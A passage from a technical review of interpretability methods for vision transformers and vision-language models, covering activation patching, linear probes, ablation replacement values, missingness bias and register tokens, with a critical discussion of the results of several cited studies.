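| Tokens moved | Source | Target | Answer changes | Layers where this works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Early |
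| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Square | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Square | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Final |

The early results are expected, because patching before the first block amounts to drawing or erasing the rectangle. The effect then disappears as information about the rectangle spreads to other tokens, much as replacing a background stopped working in the Waterbirds experiments.

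The results for the square are stranger, because both images contain the same square in the same place. Its token is identical in the two runs until the first attention step, so any later difference must come from the rectangle. When patching the square's token changes the answer from 1 to 2, the patch has therefore transferred something the token picked up from the rest of the image. The patch is unlikely to have changed the answer through general damage, because patching in either direction moved the answer to the source image's count.

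The architecture again fixes both ends of the curve for the CLS token, but in reverse, since a swap must fail at the input and succeed after the last block. The experiment also shows that the CLS token determines the output only near the end of the network.

### The probes beside the patches

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the count from a single token. For each image they used CLS, one random object token and one random background token. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

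| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on object tokens | Low | Rising, but well short of precise | Above 90% |
| Patching an object present in both images | No flip | Flips the answer | No flip |
| Probe on CLS | Low | Rises above 90% | High |
| Patching CLS | No flip | No flip | Flips the answer |

Patching results contradict two conclusions that a researcher would probably draw from the probes alone. The first is that the model has finished counting in CLS by the middle layers, and the second is that the object tokens matter most at the end.

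### How a readable token can have no effect

A token has no effect if no later block uses it. This is always true of the patch tokens after the last block, as explained earlier. In one of Huang and Chang's examples, patching the object tokens stopped working from layer 9 onwards, counting from 0, although two more blocks could have carried information from those tokens to CLS. They suggest that attention no longer passes the count along at that stage.

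Another possibility is that CLS still reads the patch tokens, but many of them hold the same information. In the final layers, probes could also read the count from background tokens. A ViT-B/32 has 49 patch tokens at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, and if most of them carry the count, replacing one will hardly change the answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that interventions on one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Replacing all the patch tokens together while leaving CLS alone could distinguish the two explanations. If the answer changed, the model would still be using the final object tokens, but redundantly.

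The copies could come from CLS itself. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) limited how much patch tokens in DINOv2-L could attend to CLS. Blocking this attention completely reduced the average norm of the outlier tokens in plain background regions from 523 to 124. Those tokens had drawn heavily on CLS several blocks before their norms grew, so Ma and colleagues conclude that global information leaks into patches by this route. But the counting model is derived from a supervised ViT-B/32. Vilas and colleagues cut this connection in models of that kind without any loss of readable class information, so the counting model's patches may well get the count from one another. Cutting the connection in the counting model and repeating the probes would show whether the copies come from CLS.

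The CLS token in the middle layers needs a different explanation, because later blocks certainly use that token. They also keep adding to it. Suppose the final logit difference between 2 and 1 is the sum of what CLS holds halfway through and what later attention contributes. In the two-object run these amounts are +1 and +4, and in the one-object run they are −1 and −4. A probe only has to tell +1 from −1, which is easy if there is little noise. Moving the halfway CLS token from the one-object run into the two-object run gives

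$$-1 + 4 = 3$$

and the model still answers 2. The remaining patch tokens belong to the two-object image, and they supply its count again. Huang and Chang give a similar account, in which attention is still writing to CLS when the probe first succeeds. Once the writing is over, patching CLS works because the token brings along everything the source run had computed up to that point, a feature of patching that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It doesn't follow that the last layers do the counting.

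Information can also stay readable after the model last uses it, because a network need not erase it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, may have found a case of this. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched open one. Probes could read how deeply a position was nested, yet removing the corresponding directions from the residual stream had almost no effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1 point for a random connection. But when they changed the queries and keys instead, they found that the readable directions do help determine where attention goes. A null result from removing information at one place in the network therefore doesn't rule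 out its use at another.

The same gap appears in human vision. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites research in which researchers could decode an object's category from signals across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

### How a token can matter when a probe reads little from it

The object tokens in the middle layers show the opposite disagreement, partly because the probe had a harder task than the patch. The probe had to identify the exact count from ten possibilities, using one set of weights for every position and both shapes, while the patch only had to transfer whatever distinguishes one particular image from another at a fixed position. Patching in a token that encodes "at least one more object nearby" would change the model's answer from 1 to 2, but the same token would be little help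 to a probe in telling 7 from 8. A probe trained only on images with one or two objects would be a fairer comparison.

The probe may also have had too little data. If Huang and Chang used one object token from each of the 750 training images, the probe had fewer examples than the 768 numbers in each token. A linear probe can fit such a training set perfectly and still do badly on new images. The CLS probe succeeded with equally few examples, but CLS is always the same kind of token, whereas the object tokens come from all over the grid. Huang and Chang could easily have generated more images, which would have given the claim of weak decodability better support. The object tokens might also encode the count in a form that a linear probe can't read.

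It is also uncertain whether the patched activation carries a count. Removing the rectangle takes away one of two objects but also three of four black patches, so the square's token might instead encode the amount of black in the image. Comparing one rectangle with three separate squares would change the count while keeping the black area the same.

### Three and four objects

In their appendix, Huang and Chang also patch between images that differ by more than one object. These patches are better tests of what the middle-layer tokens contain, because the answer can fall between the two images' object counts.

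| Source image | Target image | Tokens moved | Answer after patching | Layers (from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 | 7–8 |
| Rectangle, two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and one square | 2 | Not given |
| Rectangle, two squares (3) | Two squares (2) | Both squares | 3 | 6–9 |
| Rectangle, three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 | 6–8 |
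| Rectangle, three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and one square | 3, then 2 | 6–7, then 8 |
| Rectangle, three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and two squares | Never 4 | – |

Moving only the rectangle's tokens gives the result that is easiest to interpret, since the target already contains the same rectangle. If the moved tokens recorded only that a rectangle is there, the answer would not change. If they held the exact total and the model relied on them alone, the answer would become 3 or 4. It became 2 both times. Huang and Chang take this as support for their view that middle-layer object tokens hold a rough count, which shifts the answer towards the source's total but doesn't reliably make it match.

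An exact count in those tokens could give the same results. The CLS token, the background and the positions of the missing squares all still come from the one-object run, so a model that combines evidence from many tokens would produce a count between 1 and 4 even if the inserted tokens encoded the number exactly. The one patch that restored the full count only had to raise it by one, so a shift of a little over half that distance would have been enough.

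The failures to reach the full count are also less telling than they seem, because none of the reported patches restored every missing square. In the four-object case, patching in the rectangle and two squares at the input produces an image with three objects, so 3 is the right answer. The patch with the rectangle and one square is more informative. At the input it would produce an image with two objects, but when it was applied at layers 6 and 7 the model answered 3, so by then the patched tokens encoded more than the presence of their own objects.

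These results come from one checkpoint of one model, trained on artificial images whose objects fit the patch grid exactly. Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images and report that the pattern was general, but they give no success rates. They also used the same 1,000 images for fine-tuning and probing, and the network's activations may differ on images it has not seen. The perfect test accuracy makes a large difference unlikely, though it can't exclude one in the middle layers. Tokens may also have quite different roles when the model processes real photographs, where objects overlap and share patches.

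### Counts that a model holds but doesn't report

Vision-language models sometimes give the wrong count even though a probe can recover the right one. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained one set of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the model's own answer, both from the final text token. The probes could recover the true count at earlier layers than the model's answer, and the two sets relied on largely different directions.

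To test for a causal effect, El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed the token in InternVL2-1B along the probe's direction, from the wrong count towards the right one. On one set of images, accuracy rose from about 27 percent to nearly 46, while random directions left it unchanged or lowered it. The probe had therefore found a direction that influences the answer. But they used the correct label to choose the direction for each image, so the intervention supplied the right count and would have helped even a model that had never computed it.

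### When visual evidence loses out

A vision-language model shown a blue banana may output "yellow". It might not have encoded the blue, or it might have encoded it but still produced an answer based on a learned association between bananas and yellow. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) examined these two possibilities in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours.

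Probes could detect the altered colour a tenth of the way through the language model, with an AUC of at least 0.86 in all seven of the smaller models. They did equally well whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. InternVL2, for instance, favoured the usual colour in 212 of the 493 cases, and the probe's average confidence in the visible colour was 0.961 for those failures and 0.958 for the successes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the visible colour but prior knowledge overrides it. They acknowledge that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a better test of this, because a probe trained without them could succeed by detecting some other trace of the recolouring.

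They also found that the final gap between the logits for the visible and the usual colour predicted success across models, with a rank correlation of 0.85, while the strength of the encoding did not. The link between the logit gap and success is almost true by definition, because the model's answer depends on which logit is higher.

In the causal test, nine of the models each processed 100 of the pictures, with activations inserted from the run on the ordinary, yellow version. Replacing only the last token's activations, as is usual in language model research, left 90 to 98 percent of the outputs unchanged. Replacing those of the full sequence switched 60 to 84 percent of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one.

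The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because a patch that covers every token always reproduces the source run's output. The next word must be the one the model would give for the yellow banana, so the 60 to 84 percent mostly reflects how often the model named the visible colour in one picture and the usual colour in the other. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that no answer switched in the opposite direction, but such a switch was also unlikely because every source picture shows the usual colour.

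Patching only the image tokens reproduced 70 percent of the effect of patching the whole sequence in Qwen2-VL, 81 percent in InternVL2 and nearly all of it in the other seven models. Patching only the text tokens switched at most 2 percent of answers. At the layers tested, then, the colour information that determines the answer is still in the image tokens.

Whether last-token patching fails depends on the layer, just as the CLS results do. The model produces its answer from the last token, so replacing that token's representation after the final layer would have to change the next word. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues show examples for three models, and in these they patched one or two layers before the point where, on average, the visible colour overtakes the usual one in the last token's readout. Later layers could still move the colour from the image tokens to the last token.

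Most of these patches also start from cases that the model gets right, turning a correct "blue" into "yellow". This confirms that the models use colour information when they answer correctly. The evidence that blue was also present in the failures, but overridden, comes mainly from the probes. Adding a direction that separates recoloured from ordinary pictures raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points in three models, so some failures are reversible, but only a few. A more direct test would insert the image tokens from a picture that the model gets wrong into a run where the model normally follows what it sees, such as one with a less familiar object, and check whether the answer becomes "blue".

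## Ablation: what replaces the removed activation

Unlike patching, ablation is meant only to remove information, but most activations can't be removed without putting another value in their place. Even leaving a module's output out of the residual stream is equivalent to adding a vector of 768 zeros to each token. The replacement value can itself disrupt the model's computation.

### Five replacements

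Let $a(x)$ be the activation that a component produces on image $x$, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the activation's mean and covariance over a reference set of images $D$. Four replacements are

$$\tilde a_{\text{zero}}=0,\qquad \tilde a_{\text{mean}}=\mu,\qquad \tilde a_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma),\qquad \tilde a_{\text{resample}}=a(x')\ \text{with}\ x'\sim D$$

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fifth, the constant that disturbs the model least:

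$$\tilde a_{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;c),\,f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's normal output, $f(x;c)$ is its output when the constant $c$ replaces the activation, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The constant is the same for every image.

| Replacement | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing of the activation | The image's content, and whatever the activation has in common across images |
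| Mean | What the reference images have in common | All differences between images |
| Matched Gaussian noise | The mean, the spread and the correlations between coordinates | The image's content and any finer structure, such as clusters |
| Resampled | The range of values the component really produces | The match between the activation and this image |
| Optimal | Whatever constant suits the later layers best | The image's content |

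Mean and resampling ablation also depend on the reference set, the images used to produce the replacement activation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these methods delete only the information that varies within that set. Averaging over goldfinch photographs therefore preserves the information that the image shows a goldfinch, which averaging over all of ImageNet would remove. Similarly, averaging separately at each of the 196 patch positions preserves information about position. Kousar and Zia note that researchers often leave the reference set, replacement value and performance measure unstated, although the result depends on all three.

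Mean-substitution averages the activations and runs the model once per image, while resampling runs the model with many different replacements and averages the effects. A single resampling draw is therefore not enough, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains.

### A two-number example

Suppose a component outputs $(10, s)$, where $s$ is $+1$ if the bird faces left and $-1$ if it faces right, and both are equally common. The first number is the same for every image, so it carries no information about any of them. The mean is $(10, 0)$, and the average squared distance from the mean, $v$, is 1. In root mean square, the replacements move the activation by

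$$\text{zero: }\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+v}=\sqrt{101}\approx 10,\qquad \text{mean: }\sqrt{v}=1,\qquad \text{resampled: }\sqrt{2v}=\sqrt{2}$$

Resampling leaves the activation unchanged in half the cases and moves it by 2 in the other half, so the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{2}$. Matched noise produces the same root-mean-square change. Zeroing changes the activation much more, almost entirely because it removes the 10. A later section describes how to control for the size of the change.

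The harm depends on how a later block uses the two numbers. The table gives the accuracy of three possible blocks. One works whenever the first number is above 5. Another uses the sign of the second number to determine which way the bird faces. The last works whenever the absolute value of the second number is at least 0.5.

| Replacement | Needs the first number | Reads the sign of $s$ | Needs only the size of $s$ |
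|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Mean | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Matched Gaussian noise | 100% | 50% | 62% |
| Resampled | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Optimal | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Zeroing disables the block that needs the first number, although that block never uses $s$. A researcher who ran only this ablation might conclude that the model relies on which way the bird faces. The block that reads the sign does rely on it, and every replacement reduces that block to guessing. The last column shows how a mean can mislead. The mean of the second number is 0, which no image produces, so using it breaks a block that works equally well for both values that do occur. Only the block that depends on the image's content fails under resampling.

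### A zero vector inside a transformer

In a vision transformer, a zeroed token first meets the normalisation at the start of the next block. The usual version, LayerNorm, computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\bar z}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z)+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\bar z$ and $\mathrm{var}(z)$ are the mean and variance of the token's own 768 numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $z=0$, the fraction is zero and only the learned bias $\beta$ remains. The token then has the query $W_Q\beta+b_Q$, the key $W_K\beta+b_K$ and the value $W_V\beta+b_V$, which are the same for every image.

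The other tokens still attend to the zeroed token. Suppose a wing patch had been giving it 30 percent of its attention, and the new key lowers that to 1 percent. Attention weights must sum to 100 percent, so the combined share of the other tokens rises from 70 to 99 percent, and each of their weights grows by 41 percent. The wing patch therefore loses the information it received from the token and receives more from all the others. If the new key instead matches many queries, attention shifts toward the zeroed token, and the same constant value spreads through the image. The zeroed token also attends to the others, so it is no longer zero by the end of the block.

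Setting a token to zero also has a different effect from shrinking it. LayerNorm rescales its input, so shrinking a token to a tenth of its size leaves the input to the next attention step almost unchanged, while setting it to exactly zero replaces that input with LayerNorm's bias, $\beta$.

Zeroing a module's output is milder because it leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, but normalisation can still amplify the effect. If the module supplied most of a token's norm, removing its output makes the token's remaining components larger after the next LayerNorm.

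Training also determines how unusual a zero is. *The Hydra Effect* describes zeros as typically out of distribution for networks trained without some form of layer dropout. DeiT was trained with one form, stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole attention or MLP modules. The largest DINOv2 model was too, but the smaller ones were distilled without it. Stochastic depth exposes a model to missing module outputs, but not to zeroed tokens. Li and Janson argue that dropout makes zeroing a more accurate measure of lost information, but also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, so that each one looks less important.

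### Missing information and misleading information

Much of the evidence on replacements comes from language models. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting an input before restoring activations: adding strong Gaussian noise to the vectors of key words, and swapping those words for similar ones. When they tested GPT-2 XL on factual recall, the effect of restoring activations peaked in the middle layers, and the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

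A second task suggests why. GPT-2 small completed sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere and John gives an object to someone. Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on ordinary sentences 58 percent of their attention went to the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, while noise split the attention, with 26 percent on one name and 21 percent on the other. Restoring the outputs of the heads that direct this attention recovered the full effect after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the names.

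Zhang and Nanda extend the concern to any intervention that gives a layer unfamiliar inputs, including ablation. They call their evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks the swaps gave sharper peaks than the noise did. Their noise was stronger than the matched noise above, with three times the standard deviation of the word vectors.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing an activation with its mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, because zero is not a special value for the model. Both replacements still remove all the information the activation carries about an input, so neither shows which part of that information the model's output depended on.

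Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts information that may point to a different input or conflict with the other activations.

Suppose the block that reads the sign of $s$ normally gives the correct direction a probability of 98 percent. If the mean replaces the activation, the block gives each direction 50 percent. With resampling, it still gives the correct direction 98 percent in half the cases, but gives the wrong direction 98 percent in the other half. Accuracy is 50 percent either way, but the average KL divergence from the original output, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is 0.60 for the mean and 1.87 for resampling. Resampling has the higher divergence because it adds evidence from another image, while both methods remove the original information about the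 sign.

Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. If a replacement doesn't depend on the image, it is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected loss of a random choice is an average of the constants' losses, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. So, with $\Delta$ for the loss that an ablation causes,

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}}\le \Delta_{\text{zero}},\quad \Delta_{\text{opt}}\le \Delta_{\text{mean}},\quad \Delta_{\text{opt}}\le \Delta_{\text{resample}}$$

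If zeroing a component barely changes the output, this inequality implies that some constant does at least as well as zero, so the model can work without the component's content on those images. A large loss under zeroing gives only an upper limit on the loss from deleting that content. Even when the loss is small, other components may have compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in language models in which backup components made up for about 70 percent of a lost contribution.

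Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task with the two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss under zeroing, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation. Nearly nine tenths of the median component's apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from the replacement. The methods also ranked the components differently. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the earlier measure that Li and Janson considered best, which takes replacements from a matched sentence with different names. The correlation for zeroing was 0.59.

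The method can take a lot of computation. The version that *MIB* (2025) describes starts from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each component. If a component always conveys something definite, there may be no neutral constant to find. The search may also find a vector that activates a route the model doesn't normally use, although Li and Janson think this is unlikely on complex tasks.

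They also object to the common defence that resampling keeps activations realistic. The activations in a layer are so closely related that the others almost determine the value of any one neuron. A block's output for an image of a tractor is realistic by itself, but it never occurs alongside the other activations for an image of a goldfinch. Nearly any replacement creates an impossible combination, so what matters in practice is whether later layers react to the mismatch. The mean is the best constant replacement if those layers respond linearly and the loss is squared error, but otherwise it can be arbitrarily bad.

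### Where the choice made little difference

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether conclusions about circuits depend on what replaces the removed activations. A circuit is a small set of components that researchers think is responsible for a behaviour. In five language models and six tasks, they compared replacing the activations of each task's circuit with zeros and replacing them with their mean. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97.

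They also removed random sets with the same number and kinds of components, to account for the damage that any removal of that size would do. With one of their two circuit-finding methods, removing the real circuit did extra damage averaging 56 percent of the original accuracy under zeroing and 59 percent under the mean. Their main conclusion, that removing a task's own circuit hurts that task hardly more than removing another task's, held under both replacements. The difference was 0.7 points under zeroing and 1.6 under the mean.

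Zeroing can therefore give the same result as a less disruptive method, though the two may be more likely to agree when the ablation is so large. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits for individual prompts contained on average 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and a model that loses most of those blocks will probably fail whatever constant replaces them. The choice mattered more for circuits made of individual neurons, where the gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's circuit was 29.4 points with zeroing and 36.1 points with mean ablation.

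### Removing part of the picture

Researchers who remove parts of an image face the same problem. They often paint the region black, but a black square is still visual input, and in the counting experiments described earlier it was one of the objects.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* for errors caused by the replacement pixels rather than by the loss of what they hide. They blacked out 16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When half of each image was blacked out, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated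 to the original ones.

A vision transformer's input is a set of tokens that already carry their positions, so the experimenter can instead delete a region's tokens before the first block and let attention run over the rest. A small ViT tested this way kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were removed, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

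The bias also affected LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching them off in many combinations. Jain and colleagues generated LIME explanations with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed little more than random ones. Deleting the regions that LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than deleting random regions, but for the ViT, LIME's ranking was clearly better than chance.

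The main comparison changes the architecture and the removal method together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Retraining helps separate their effects. ResNet-50 became much more stable after training on images with half the patches blacked out, which suggests that unfamiliar black patches had caused much of its instability. The same kind of retraining made little difference to the ViT.

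*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) discards tokens to avoid missingness bias, and shows masked images that a ViT still classified correctly but ResNet-50 did not. Its claim that discarding tokens causes no such bias is probably too strong. If all of a goldfinch's patches are deleted, the positions of the remaining tokens still trace its outline. A model trained only on the full grid may also react to a shorter sequence. MAE is an exception because its encoder was trained on a quarter of the patches.

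*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects the output instead. Its method, MCal, leaves the classifier alone and passes the class scores $z$ for a masked image through a learned map:

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the one for the intact image. The map can undo a general drift towards "crossword puzzle", because it applies the same correction to every image. But it is trained to recover the original prediction even when the mask hides the evidence for that prediction, so it may also make some regions look less important than they are.

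### The Token Replacement Test

Since each replacement fails in a different way, running several on the same model is more informative than running one. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) turns this into a standard procedure, the Token Replacement Test, and applies it to vision-language models that generate extra tokens before answering, as a kind of visual working memory. These tokens often raise accuracy, but the cause could be the extra computation or a useful effect on training rather than the tokens' content.

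The test keeps the image, the question and the number of tokens fixed and changes only the tokens' values. Reinserting the model's own tokens checks that the procedure works. Zeros and raw random vectors remove the content. Matched random vectors also remove it but keep the usual scale and statistics. Repeating the first token removes the differences between tokens. Where a correct answer exists, such as a true depth map, inserting it shows whether better content would help. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

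| Replacement | CoVT, 2D questions | Mirage, spatial planning | Qwen2.5-VL, continuous depth tokens | Qwen2.5-VL, discrete depth tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own tokens | 76.26 | 76.25 | 68.55 | 71.24 |
| First token repeated | 76.26 | 75.75 | 68.01 | – |
| Matched random | 74.65 | 76.25 | – | – |
| Raw random | 21.39 | 74.75 | 67.20 | 51.34 |
| Zero or constant | 58.97 | 51.50 | – | 58.87 |
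| Correct tokens | – | 75.00 | 67.74 | 80.64 |

CoVT shows the same pattern as the two-number example. Zeroing the tokens lowers its score by 17 points, while replacing them with matched random vectors lowers it by less than 2. The model's performance evidently depends on having vectors of a familiar kind in those positions, but hardly on their specific content. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the model uses that content. It would also have been misleading for Mirage on spatial planning, where zeros lower the score by almost 25 points but even raw random vectors lower it by only 1.5.

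The discrete depth tokens show that the test can also detect real dependence on content. Correct tokens raise accuracy by 9 points and random ones lower it by 20. Constant tokens give an accuracy of 58.87 percent, the same as a version trained without depth tokens. Random tokens do worse than that, probably because they add false depth information as well as removing the correct information.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence. Repeating CoVT's first token left its accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, so the tokens may already have been near-copies of each other. The differences for continuous depth tokens are at most five of 372 images. Mirage scored 26.08 percent on a depth task before its tokens were zeroed, which is no better than chance, since guessing the nearest of three, four or five points would average 26.1 percent. Zeroing the tokens cut accuracy to 8.06 percent,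 and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is much more sensitive to them on this task. But Mirage showed no ability to judge depth before the ablation, and a score far below chance more likely means that the zeros stopped it from giving usable answers, since the scoring counts unparseable answers as wrong.

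## Register tokens: does the model use their content?

Users discard register tokens at the output, so these tokens can affect a result only through other tokens that attend to them. A probe can decode an image's class from them, and zeroing them severely degrades the model's performance. Neither finding shows whether the model needs the information a register holds about a particular image or only needs some register-like vector.

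### What the registers replaced

Darcet and colleagues added registers to get rid of outlier patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, these high-norm tokens separate from the others around layer 15, and they appear only after about a third of training. Only the three largest of the six model sizes had them. To find out what the outliers hold, the researchers trained linear classifiers on a single token per image, with these accuracies in percent:

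| Token | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |
| Random outlier patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Random ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |

An outlier is nearly as useful as the CLS token for telling aircraft apart, while an ordinary patch is of little use. But outliers hold less local information. A probe correctly predicted the position of 41.7 percent of ordinary patches and only 22.8 percent of outliers.

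In a model with one register, no outliers remained. A probe on the register identified aircraft with 71.1 percent accuracy, close to the 73.3 percent for outliers in a comparable model without registers. Registers mostly helped with tasks that need clean patch tokens. On one benchmark, they raised the success rate of a method for finding objects without labels from 35.3 to 55.4 percent of images. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3 to 84.8 percent.

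In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on a wider range of models. In the giant DINOv2, a classifier was right 68.3 percent of the time when given an outlier and 50.0 percent when given an ordinary patch. They found similar gaps in a medium-sized DeiT3 and in the base model of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, so outliers aren't confined to very large models. In DINOv2-Large, they found that patches can attract a lot of attention from CLS without having an unusual norm. The small and base DINOv2 models had no clear outliers. Most of the experiments below use those two sizes, so the registers in them had no clear outliers to replace.

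Baxevanakis and colleagues then gave the classifier the registers along with the CLS token and the average patch. Accuracy went from 82.3 to 82.1 percent in the small DINOv2 and from 86.6 to 86.7 percent in the large one. The registers may hold plenty of class information, but the classifier could already get it from the other tokens.

### Registers that nobody trained

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers to a few neurons. In OpenCLIP's base model, high norms first appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at outlier positions. For each of these neurons, the researchers copied its highest activation in the image to a token they chose and set its activation to zero at every other token. The high norm then appeared at the chosen token, which did not happen when they used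 random neurons.

The chosen token can also be an extra one that starts as a vector of zeros, which gives the model a register it never had in training. In DINOv2-Large, adding such a register raised the segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as a model trained with registers. Object discovery rose from 32.2 to 53.8 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained with registers.

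This result shows that a model can use a register without having trained with one. Parodi and colleagues also take it as a hint that what a register holds may not be critical, but the experiment doesn't show that, because "untrained" describes only the token's starting value. In every run, the neurons fill the token with activations computed from the image, and a probe could decode ImageNet classes from it with 84.5 percent accuracy, slightly better than from a trained register (83.1 percent).

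In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether the model uses the registers' content. They zeroed the responsible neurons in OpenCLIP without moving the activations elsewhere, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. They then gave each attention head one extra key and one extra value, both fixed at the average that an added register had produced over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3 percent. The fixed vectors are the same for every image, so for this task the model needed something to attend to but did not need it to carry information about the image.

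### How a constant can be useful

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already proposed that registers work as constants in the attention step. Suppose a register has the same key $k'$ and value $v'$ for every image. A token with query $q$ then receives

$$(1-p)\,A(q) + p\,v', \qquad p = \frac{e^{q^{\top}k'/\sqrt{d}}}{e^{q^{\top}k'/\sqrt{d}}+\sum_j e^{q^{\top}k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

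where $A(q)$ is what the head would output from the other tokens alone, and $k_j$ are those tokens' keys. The share $p$ still depends on the image, because the query and the other keys do. A constant register therefore lets a head weaken its own output for some tokens and images and keep it strong for others. Removing the register, or changing its key, disturbs this balance in every head that used it.

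To test the idea, Sun and colleagues replaced all four registers of DINOv2 with their averages over 10,000 ImageNet images, at the output of every layer. Accuracy went from 81.9 to 81.7 percent in the small model, from 84.8 to 85.0 in the base model and from 86.3 to 86.2 in the large model, and stayed at 87.0 in the giant model. The large and giant results are especially relevant because those are the sizes that develop outliers without registers.

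One result from Jiang and colleagues suggests that the constant doesn't fully explain the registers' effect. They merged the four trained registers of DINOv2-Large into a single token by keeping, for each coordinate, the value with the largest magnitude. In the last attention layer, this token's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 to the four registers' combined contribution. Large activations evidently account for most of that contribution, though the four registers may also do something that one token can't reproduce.

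### Replacing the registers after every block

Parodi and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of replacements. They tested DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, each in the small and base sizes. They altered the registers after every block, which prevents the registers from carrying information about the image from one block to the next. Besides zeroing, they tried mean-substitution using each layer's average over 5,000 ImageNet images, noise that matched each coordinate's mean and variance but not the correlations between coordinates, and shuffling within a batch, with a fresh draw at every layer.

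They measured performance on four tasks. For classification, they trained a linear probe on the CLS token with 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 10,000. For retrieval, the model had to match two altered views of the same photograph. For correspondence, it had to find the patch in one view that shows the same spot as a given patch in another. For segmentation, a linear probe labelled each patch with one of 21 classes.

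These are the results for the small models. The first three measures are percentages, and the last is the average cosine similarity between each final patch token and its value in the unaltered run.

| Model and registers | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unaltered | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2, zeroed | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 0.605 |
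| DINOv2, mean | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 0.959 |
| DINOv2, noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 0.955 |
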